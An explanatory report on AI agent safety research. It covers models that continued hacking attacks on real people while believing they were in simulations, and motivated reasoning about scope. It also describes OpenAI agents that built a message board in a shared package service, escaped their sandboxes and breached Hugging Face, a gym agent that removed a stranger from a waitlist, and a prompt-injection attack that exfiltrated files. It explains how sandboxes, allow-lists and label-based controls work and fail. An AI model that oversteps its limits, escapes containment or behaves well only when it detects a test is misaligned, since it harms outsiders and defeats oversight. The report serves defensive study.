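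Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Long tasks outgrow the amount of text a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Here, the summary called real people "personas", which carried the mistake into the rest of the task. The researchers removed the misleading words, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the models continue in a simulation.

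With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Opus 5.5, did not attack.

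Anthropic's one-line statement stopped Mythos 5 from pursuing its original plan, but AISI's 16 additions did not. The experiments differ in several ways, but placement probably matters. Anthropic put its line in the most recent tool result, whereas AISI put its information in a summary of past work. The fading scope reminder also suggests that placement matters.

The models' reasons for believing they were in a simulation were often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers as evidence that the maintainer was a planted AI system, though many human programmers have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favoring the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning, which is close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. It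 is also a problem for oversight, because an automatic reviewer can accept the same arguments the model did.

### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The software that ran the scenarios actively tried to provoke misbehavior, so these percentages do not estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

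AISI's larger experiment used 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues also recorded how often each model correctly stated in its written reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
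| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Mythos 5.1 scored 33% in Anthropic's experiment and 0.3% in AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harmful action and used different scenarios, so the figures do not contradict each other, but neither measures how the model behaves in general.

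The two zeros in the table also have different explanations, which a count of harmful actions can't distinguish. When Opus 5.5 held back, its stated reasons were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Both organizations found that the newer Claude models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested.

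The best evidence for training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave it more practice at respecting limits, including tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left some early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. The comparison is fairly convincing because both models had the same starting point. But the scores came from simulated tests, so they don't rule out that the extra training also made the model better at noticing tests.

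### How often models recognize a test

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* treats alignment tests, which measure whether a model will misbehave, as separate from and less mature than tests of what a model can do, such as tests of hacking skill. An agent that knows it is taking an alignment test may behave well only for the test, so the result is informative only to the extent that the agent does not know it is being tested or does not behave differently because of it.

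Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness from evaluation awareness. Simulation awareness is an agent's belief that the systems around it are not real. It can make harmful actions more likely in tests, because the agent thinks nobody will be hurt. They use evaluation awareness to mean the belief that someone is testing the agent's conduct, and this belief generally led the models not to attack. A test can therefore overstate the risk if the agent suspects a simulation, or understate it if the agent suspects an evaluation.

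Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers correctly included testing alignment as at least part of the purpose. The true rate of recognition during the task may lie between these figures. The 2% could be too low because models do not write down everything that influences them, and the 45% could be too high because the question itself may have prompted the idea. The newer Claude models showed much higher awareness by both measures, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

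In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said the environment was fake. Being right about this is a weak excuse, because Mythos 5 had said the same about the real internet. Anthropic also notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may incline its models to assume a simulation when they are unsure. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

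### When not knowing supports a claim about behavior

Suppose an agent behaves well in a test, and nothing it can observe distinguishes the test from real work. By the argument behind the knowledge of preconditions principle, it then has no basis for acting differently in real work. This is noninterference with an unusual secret, which is whether the agent is being tested.

Keeping a test confidential from the agent supports only one claim about its behavior, that it will act in real work as it did in the test. It does not make the agent safer. If the agent published harmful releases in 5% of tests without knowing they were tests, there would be good reason to expect harmful releases in about 5% of similar real tasks.

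In practice an agent recognizes some tests and misses others. Let m be the rate of harmful actions in all test runs, r the share of runs in which the agent recognizes the test, a the harm rate in those runs, and h the harm rate in the rest. Then

m = r × a + (1 − r) × h

The company wants to know h, since an agent doing real work usually has no test to recognize. Because a cannot be less than zero,

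h ≤ m ÷ (1 − r)

The table shows how this limit grows if testers observe harm in 1% of runs. The first two rows use the two recognition rates for Mythos 5 as examples.

| Share of tests the agent recognizes | Highest possible harm rate in the other tests |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% |
| 45% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

Moderate recognition weakens the evidence only slightly, but nearly complete recognition makes the test almost worthless as a guide to unobserved behavior. The limit also treats the 1% as exact. When testers observe no harm, the number of informative runs matters. Suppose the company rehearses 300 releases, each containing a planted harmful change, and the release agent refuses to publish every time. If the agent never recognizes a rehearsal, the company can estimate that the agent would publish less than about 1% of such releases, the same bound as for 300 runs that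 produce no leak. If the agent recognizes 270 of them, perhaps because the practice server has no customers, only 30 runs are informative and the bound rises to about 10%.

Estimating r is difficult. Counting the runs in which the agent mentions a test misses those in which it recognizes the test without saying so. A company could also mix records of rehearsals with records of real releases and ask the model to sort them. If the model does no better than chance, that is useful evidence that it can't tell the records apart, but an agent at work can also investigate its environment. Anthropic's internal research model examined security certificates and response times to find out whether its internet was real. It reached the wrong answer, but a more careful agent could use similar checks to identify a test correctly.

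The tests that the agent doesn't recognize also have to resemble real work, and they may not if it recognizes the most demanding tests. Even a perfectly disguised test provides no evidence about situations it doesn't cover. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its scope, and its pre-release tests did not reveal behavior this severe.

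Tests may become easier to recognize over time if descriptions of them enter the training data of later models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it, and has made similar scenarios a standard part of its testing. A company that relies on a hidden test should measure recognition again for each new model, as it would repeat a test of refusals.

Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. Access to the real internet, which AISI used, is more convincing than any imitation, but it means the agent's misbehavior can affect real people. The people running such a test need limits on the agent's actions that hold even if it misbehaves in the ways the test is meant to detect.

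Published safety arguments already depend on this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe, widespread and unknown misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe." In safety-case terms, this possibility is an undercutting defeater for the inference from the models' behavior in tests to their behavior elsewhere.

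## Sandboxes

An agent that works with real files or a real network needs limits that hold even when it misbehaves, and engineers usually use a sandbox to enforce them. Sandboxes differ greatly in what they restrict, so nobody can check the claim that an agent is sandboxed unless it specifies the restrictions.

### The separate limits

A sandbox can restrict five things, and an engineer can usually tighten one restriction without tightening the others. All five work from outside the model.

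| Limit | What it can prevent | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Which files the code can read | Learning what is in the other files | Confidentiality control |
| Which files the code can change | Altering or deleting the other files | Behavioral control |
| Which programs and system functions the code can use | Taking control of the machine | Behavioral control |
| Which networks the code can reach | Looking things up outside; sending data or attacks out | MIXED: both kinds |
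| What the agent shares with other agents | Learning from other agents; influencing them | MIXED: both kinds |

If each of the five limits were either on or off, there would be 32 possible configurations, and 31 of them would restrict something. People could reasonably call any of those 31 a sandbox, but 15 of them give the agent unrestricted network access, and 15 let it change any file on the machine. Real limits also come in degrees, which makes the word even vaguer.

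A safety case has to match each claim to the limits it needs. The claim that an agent cannot leak a customer list holds if the agent cannot read the list, or if it can read the list but has no way to pass it on. The second case requires closing the network, any storage the agent shares with other agents, and any folder that another program copies elsewhere. The claim that the agent cannot delete the list requires a limit on changing files instead. The limit on system functions supports all the others, because code that takes control of a machine may be able to switch off any limit the machine enforces.

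A sandbox that hides the user's files can still reveal who runs it and on what infrastructure. AISI asked an agent called OpenClaw to find out what it could about where it was running and why. The agent identified the organization, worked out the full name of an AISI employee and gathered details of the cloud provider. It did not need to escape its container, since much of this came from settings and certificates it could read from inside. Such details could also help an agent recognize that it is being tested.

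Sandboxes also can't contain the effects of many tool calls, which occur outside them, such as on a mail server or in a booking system. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource, which a sandbox can control, and what the agent may do there, which depends on its authority. In CoSAI's example, an agent handling gym reservations had permissions that limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

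Similarly, the release agent can't do its job unless its sandbox lets it reach the broker and the update server, and a harmful release takes the same route as a good one.

### Three designs from Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic described the sandboxes in three of its products. The products serve different users, and each design leaves different things exposed.

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, runs the agent's code on the company's servers in a temporary container, a walled-off group of processes and files on a shared machine. The container uses gVisor, software that adds another barrier between the code and the machine's operating system. The container's files last only for the session. The agent cannot read the user's computer, but it can read what the user supplies and what its connectors (links to outside services) return. Inside the container, it can damage only that session's files.

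An escape from the container would mainly threaten Anthropic and its other customers, so before launch Anthropic concentrated on ordinary server security, such as network configuration and authentication between internal services. This design makes the agent less useful, since it has no lasting workspace and cannot edit the user's own files. The container also does not restrict what a connector does. If a user connects a calendar and allows changes to it, the agent can delete appointments without escaping the container.

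Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's computer. At first it could read files without asking but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Users grew tired of the permission prompts within weeks, and Anthropic added a process sandbox, which uses operating system features to restrict a running program. Commands inside the sandbox can still read files, but they can write only within the project's workspace and have no network connection by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% afterward.

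That figure measures interruptions rather than harm. An agent that used to ask for permission 100 times now asks about 16 times and takes the other actions inside the sandbox without asking. Whether users are safer depends on how well the sandbox contains those actions and whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

Because this design permits reading, the agent may see private documents and credentials elsewhere on the machine. Preventing leaks then depends almost entirely on the network restriction, and once a user approves a connection, the write restriction doesn't keep those documents private. The agent can also damage anything in the workspace, including work with no backup. By design, a trusted program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can cause a command to run without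 them.

A boundary also gives no protection until it takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before the user agreed to trust the project. Anthropic now waits for that agreement before it processes the project's settings.

Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic did not expect office workers to judge whether a command was safe, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The user picks a folder to make available inside the virtual machine. Apart from that folder and one settings folder, code in the virtual machine cannot access anything on the user's computer.

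The agent can read everything in the mounted folder. How much it can damage depends on which of three modes applies: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. In the third mode, the agent can still destroy a file's contents, for example by replacing every figure in a spreadsheet with zero. The virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside its operating system, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control inside the machine.

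Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, along with tool servers that users install on their own computers, partly because any failure in the virtual machine had made the whole product unusable. The company considers the loss of security minimal because the code that the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine. A safety case would nevertheless need rewording, since a local tool may have effects anywhere on the computer. The developer could still claim that the virtual machine confines the agent's code, but not that it confines everything the agent does.

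| Design | What the agent can still read | What the agent can still damage |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary container on a server | What the user supplies and connectors return | The session's files, and whatever its connectors can change |
| Process sandbox on the user's computer | Files across the computer, unless someone blocks them | The project's workspace, and more if a command runs outside the sandbox |
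| Virtual machine with a mounted folder | The mounted folder, and whatever its tools return | The contents of that folder, and whatever tools outside the virtual machine can change |

All three descriptions assume that the software works, but the network filter Anthropic wrote itself sometimes failed. The virtual machine also kept companies' security software from monitoring the agent's activity.

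### OpenAI's shared package service

OpenAI also trains and tests its models in sandboxes, and it usually intends each agent to work alone. Some tasks allow no internet access, but programmers rely on packages, ready-made software that normally comes from public websites. OpenAI therefore ran a service on its own network that could fetch packages from the internet and supply them to the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, between May and July, agents used this shared service to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

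The incident began with tasks that the restrictions had made impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task on May 8 that depended on online documents it could not open, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package service. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some had reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the service, partly with information from these notes.

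In early July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI's staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. The staff made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. A day later the agents had a new message board and internet access again.

Those tests, called ExploitGym, measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Some agents guessed that the answers might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 10 and 13 they entered its systems, using previously unknown flaws and login credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Other agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI noticed unusual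 activity on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. It reports no effect on its own customers' data.

The isolation had rested on several limits, which failed in different ways.

| What the isolation relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents in separate runs had no tool for talking to each other | They left messages in the package service, using access that OpenAI had given them |
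| Agents without internet access could reach only the package service | They got onto the internet through the service |
| Agents had limited rights on the package service | They obtained administrator rights |
| The sandbox kept code away from the machine beneath it | On July 9 two agents gained control of the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes |
| Separate network controls blocked outgoing connections | They blocked one of those two agents at first, but it then got out through the package service |

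The communication failure is the most instructive for a safety case because it did not at first involve a break-in. The agents shared a login that let them store and read files, so they could exchange messages through those files. OpenAI had withheld communication tools but had not blocked other ways to communicate. A tester who looked only for software flaws could have approved the service and missed this channel.

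Communication also multiplies other failures. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work alone, about one escapes on average. If they share a message board, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,000 can use it. Anything an agent stores in a shared service may also remain after its sandbox closes. On July 19, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in such a service and used it to regain administrator control.

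The package service was a weak point shared by limits that looked separate. Two independent controls that each fail 1% of the time fail together once in 10,000 cases. If both controls instead fail whenever a shared service does, they fail together once in 100. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective. During its response, it removed the package service from the research environment, required a small virtual machine for every workload there and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections.

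Credential isolation would have done little to protect Hugging Face at the start, because OpenAI did not control the credentials that gave the agents their initial access and so could not have hidden them.

### Safeguards that OpenAI had reduced

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. The agents also lacked the system prompt that customers' agents receive and the automatic reviewer that checks their actions. OpenAI used monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests.

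The sandbox therefore had little support, and the tests gave agents strong reasons to look for a way around it. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face intrusion. A few agents, however, read the board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join in.

OpenAI later measured how much the missing safeguards might have helped. It found that ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons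 from the incident. The hundredfold drop is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a sandbox tested without these safeguards faces far more attempts to compromise it than one in ordinary use.

### Whether containment is enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this question at the end of September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He presents himself mainly as assessing other people's arguments. He criticizes how OpenAI's staff ran their sandboxes. One team had seen an agent posting messages in late May, but the company acted only when the service crashed, and it then rebuilt the machine without fixing a publicly known, weeks-old flaw. He also notes that escapes had continued. The week before he wrote, OpenAI had paused training of its latest internal model after catching an agent contacting a remote chatbot.

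Green's broader argument is about what agents pass to each other. In a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), Green compares the message board to the makings of a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. A worm for agents needs text that takes over an agent, and an agent that carries the text to another. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but the instructions they left in the shared service still changed what other agents did. Email, shared documents and chat could play the same role for personal assistants.

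This is a serious objection to treating a sandbox as complete protection. An office agent is nearly useless without access to email or documents, and with that access it can pass on whatever it has read, even if its own sandbox is sound. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a worm outside research, although OpenAI has published evidence that models will spread self-replicating instructions. OpenAI's agents may also have been unusually ready to cooperate, since the company believes their habit of communicating came from training on tasks where agents work together. Assistants from different developers might trust each other less.

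Anthropic advises engineers to restrict the environment first and shape the model's behavior second, because a deterministic boundary still applies when probabilistic safeguards fail. A limit on files or connections works the same way whoever gives the instruction, even if it is an employee who has been tricked, as in the exercise with the cloud credentials.

Containment also limits the damage a failure can do, which training does not. Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. If better training makes failures 10 times rarer while wider access makes the worst failure 20 times more damaging, the expected loss from that failure doubles. Anthropic thinks agent failures are becoming less likely while the damage they could do is growing.

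The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) that a virtual machine won't contain an agent skilled at hacking. He quotes an experiment by the security firm Trail of Bits with GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model. The experimenter had expected the model to escape, and its success rate removed any doubt. The experimenter concluded that a standard virtual machine has too many points of attack to contain a modern agent with hacking skills, and that even a harmless feature such as a display adds more.

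Anthropic's good experience with standard isolation software is consistent with this, because it comes from products whose users mostly want ordinary work done, while Trail of Bits used a model specialized in security. Real software has flaws and stronger models find more of them, so the strength of a sandbox depends partly on the model inside it. If the company upgraded its release agent to a model with better hacking skills, it would have to test the sandbox again, even if the sandbox had not changed.

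Anthropic became more cautious after incidents in which a configuration error had left internet access open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, and that it also needed explicit limits in the prompt, a way to verify that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene while an agent is working.

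Explicit limits are the easiest of these additions to make, and a recent experiment suggests that they help a great deal. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful placed outside. Recent models reached outside in between a fifth and a third of cases, or 21 to 32% according to a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*. The report also gives a 68 to 96% drop in attempts when the system prompt described the sandbox, stated its restrictions and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. For the newest models, the rate dropped to about 2% or less.

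The scenarios were built to tempt the models, so these rates do not predict how often agents try to leave a sandbox in ordinary work. They do show why a company would want both the prompt and the sandbox. At a rate of 2%, an agent given 1,000 equally tempting tasks would still try to leave about 20 times despite the prompt, and whether it succeeded would depend on the sandbox.

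## Allow-lists and rules on how data may flow

Most agents need some outside connections to be useful, so engineers usually open the sandbox to a short list of approved destinations. This allow-list is an enforced limit, but a list of websites restricts an agent far less than a list of permitted operations on particular accounts. Some newer systems also label data, then allow or block a call based partly on what the agent has read.

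### Destinations, arguments and owners

An allow-list can check where a request goes (or which tool it uses), what values it contains, and on whose behalf it is made. The table gives an example of each kind of rule the company might set for its release agent.

| What the rule checks | Example | What the rule still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Destination or tool | The agent may contact only the broker and the update server | Publishing any file for any of the company's products |
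| Arguments | The file must come from the company's build system and have a new version number | Publishing a product that belongs to another team |
| On whose behalf | The request must match a release that the product's manager has approved | Publishing a harmful change that the manager approved by mistake |

An allow-list of destinations is the easiest to write but leaves the most gaps. An allow-list of commands also leaves gaps if it ignores their arguments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other organizations, describes such a flaw in Claude Code. The product asked users before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it ran one common network command without asking. Anthropic had approved that command by name without restricting its arguments, so an attacker could plant text that led the agent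 to read secrets and send them out in those arguments.

### Data that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, the desktop agent for office work, can contact only listed domains, including Anthropic's service, which it needs to function. An outside party told Anthropic about an attack that used this permission. A malicious file in the user's folder contained planted instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

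Secret isolation would not have helped, because the user's credentials stayed in the computer's password store throughout and the only key involved was the attacker's. The virtual machine also worked as designed. A safety case could have included sound evidence about both controls and still have been wrong to claim that the user's files could not leave.

Anthropic had thought of an allow-list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating the list as a "capability grant", because an agent that can reach a domain can use every function the domain offers. These may include functions that the person who wrote the list didn't have in mind, and the domain's owner can add more later without any change to the list.

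CoSAI describes another example from tests of nine advanced models in a hardened sandbox. The sandbox allowed network connections only to the service that ran the model, but some agents reached other websites through web functions that the service provided.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Cowork by adding a program inside the virtual machine that checks requests to Anthropic's service. The program passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects any that use an attacker's key. The rule now restricts whose account a request uses as well as where the request goes. Anthropic's servers could not make this check because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other customer. The fix covers only one domain, so if a company's allow-list also includes a file-sharing site where anyone can open an account, that site needs a similar check.

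### The gym waitlist

In August 2026 Australian journalists reported on a man whose AI assistant had booked him into gym classes. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When the man asked the agent to move him up a waitlist, it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) notes that the man had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it.

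The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the booking software checked whether a customer could make a reservation and join a waitlist, but never checked whether the booking a customer canceled was their own.

CoSAI uses this incident to distinguish reach from authority, because the agent stayed within the access it was given. Even an allow-list that named individual functions would have allowed the request, since customers must be able to cancel their own bookings.

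CoSAI recommends tying each action to a principal (the person it is for), a resource and a condition. In the gym case, the action is canceling, the principal is the customer, the resource is one particular booking, and the condition is that the booking belongs to that customer. The best place for this check is the gym's own software, where it would apply to every customer and every agent. Someone who only uses an agent can't install it there, but they could have a broker reject any cancellation that isn't for one of their own bookings, if somebody anticipated the problem.

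Hiding other customers' booking numbers from the agent might also have worked, but only if the numbers were hard to guess and the agent had no other way to find them. That makes it a poor substitute for checking who owns a booking.

### Secrecy labels and trust labels

The allow-lists described so far permit or block each request regardless of what the agent has read. Sending a message to a colleague is usually fine, but may not be just after the agent has opened a confidential file or a web page with planted instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control information flow in every one.

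In label-based control, software outside the model attaches two labels to each piece of data. The secrecy label states who may read the data. The trust label states whether an outsider could have written or altered it. The labels come from the older models of Bell and LaPadula, for secrecy, and Biba, for integrity. When an agent combines data A with data B, the result receives a combined label:

permitted readers of the result = permitted readers of A ∩ permitted readers of B

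trust of the result = trusted if A and B are both trusted, and untrusted otherwise

The symbol ∩ means the people in both groups. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

The software usually treats everything in a model's conversation as having influenced whatever the model writes next, because it cannot reliably determine which parts did. Labels therefore only become stricter as the agent reads. After the agent reads one untrusted web page, every call it proposes counts as untrusted.

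The software then checks each tool call against two rules. The secrecy rule allows a call to send data only to people permitted to read it. The trust rule allows a call with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. Both rules are behavioral controls because they block calls rather than hide information, but they prevent different harms.

### An email task in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES system enforces both rules. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* using office tasks. In one task, the agent summarizes three emails and sends the summary to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service.

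Suppose Ana asks her agent to do this for her manager, Ben. One email is from Carol to Ana and Ben, one is from Ben to Ana, and one is from an outside supplier to Ana and Ben. The supplier's email contains planted instructions for the agent to do something else.

1. FIDES labels Ana's request as trusted.
2. The planner, which is the model that chooses tool calls, asks to read the three emails. FIDES labels their text as untrusted and records the sender and recipients of each as its permitted readers.
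3. FIDES stores the text in a variable, a named slot in memory, and shows the planner only the name of the variable. The planner's conversation therefore remains trusted.
4. The planner asks a second model to summarize whatever is in the variable. This model has no tools, so the planted text can affect what it writes but cannot make it act. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, labeled untrusted and readable by Ana and Ben only.
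5. The planner asks to send the contents of that variable to Ben. FIDES checks both rules, inserts the summary and sends the message.

At step 5, the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient are trusted because both came from Ana's request, but the summary is not trusted. A company can choose a strict trust rule that also requires the message text to be trusted, which would block this call. It can also choose a looser rule that covers only the decision and the recipient, as in this example.

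Step 3 is a confidentiality control that does support a claim about behavior, because planted instructions can redirect the planner only if it reads them, and FIDES keeps them out of the planner's conversation. The planner can still open a variable, but doing so makes its conversation untrusted, and the trust rule then restricts its later calls.

The table compares the call in step 5 with three others.

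| Proposed call | Secrecy rule | Trust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Send the summary to Ben, as Ana asked | Passes, because Ben may read all three emails | Passes |
| Send the summary to Carol, because Ana asked for that instead | Fails, because Carol received neither of the other two emails | Passes |
| Delete an appointment from Ana's private calendar, after the planner has opened the emails | Passes, because nobody else receives any information | Fails |
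| Forward Ben's email to the supplier, after the planner has opened the emails | Fails | Fails |

The deleted appointment is the important case for a safety argument because even a perfect secrecy rule would allow the deletion, which reveals nothing. Costa and colleagues say that their secrecy rule alone does not prevent prompt injection, although it limits where the attacker can send data. Their trust rule alone may still let private data go to the wrong person, but only through calls that untrusted text did not influence. The researchers assume that such disclosures are intentional.

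Some products enforce only secrecy. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which sits outside the agent's conversation and checks every call that writes or shares data. In one test, where outsiders tried to get private records from a personal assistant, FlowSeal cut the share of protected items that leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. The assistant still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses. The paper leaves prompt injection out of scope. Its results are good evidence that an assistant using FlowSeal keeps records from people who ask for them, but they provide almost no evidence that it won't delete those records.

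### How well FIDES works, and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. AgentDojo also hides 36 attacker goals in the material the agent reads. An ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, carried out 152 attacks. FIDES allowed 21 when it used only the variables, without its rules, and none when the rules were switched on.

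The zero result depends on the labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. The researchers also didn't count attacks that only changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's plan or leaking anything. So the result shows that the rules stop planted text from causing forbidden calls when the labels are right.

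The rules also blocked many legitimate tasks. Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the rules on, because the variables kept more of its conversations trusted. FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

Many of the remaining failures were intended, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust rule is meant to prevent. A bill the user wants to pay has the same label as one an attacker has planted.

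FIDES has a way to handle tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted text. Suppose Ana asks the agent to create a calendar event if any email requests a meeting. The planner can have the second model answer only yes or no, and then read the answer. A yes or no carries one bit of information, too little to contain instructions, so a company may decide to permit calls that depend on it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests, so their results don't measure how well it works.

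FIDES also allows one kind of leak. If the agent posts to a public channel only when a private email mentions a merger, anyone watching the channel can learn something about the email, even if the post contains none of the email's text. Full noninterference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent had read something secret.

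### CaMeL and SPA: planning before reading

An agent can also make its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted, as in CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), one model turns the user's request into a program and never sees the data that the program later handles. A second model, which cannot change the program, extracts information from untrusted text. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks every tool call against a policy written for that tool.

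Planted text cannot add steps to the program or change their order. Each tool's policy determines whether a planted value can end up in a sensitive field, such as the account number of a payment. These policies can express more than a pair of labels can, but someone has to write each one correctly.

Planning first also makes some work harder. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. Engineers therefore have to document the format of every tool's results in advance. An ordinary agent can look at the result and adapt.

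*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly written attack cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, another defense tested, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 40 cases, in which case CaMeL would have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor. The difference in completed tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

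Girrens and Wang's own design, SPA, goes further than CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner writes its plan in a small language with only six kinds of steps, such as calling a tool, branching on a condition or showing a result to the user. A checking program follows the labels through every step. If a step runs only when some condition holds, it inherits the labels of the data in that condition, so SPA covers the kind of leak in the merger example. If the check fails, SPA ends the request and doesn't let the planner try again, because with repeated attempts the planner might find a bad plan that passes the check.

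SPA also keeps labels on results that it stores for later. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that looks up an invoice on Monday and is told to pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put a false account number in the invoice, the number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday. The planner receives only a description of the stored invoice, not its contents.

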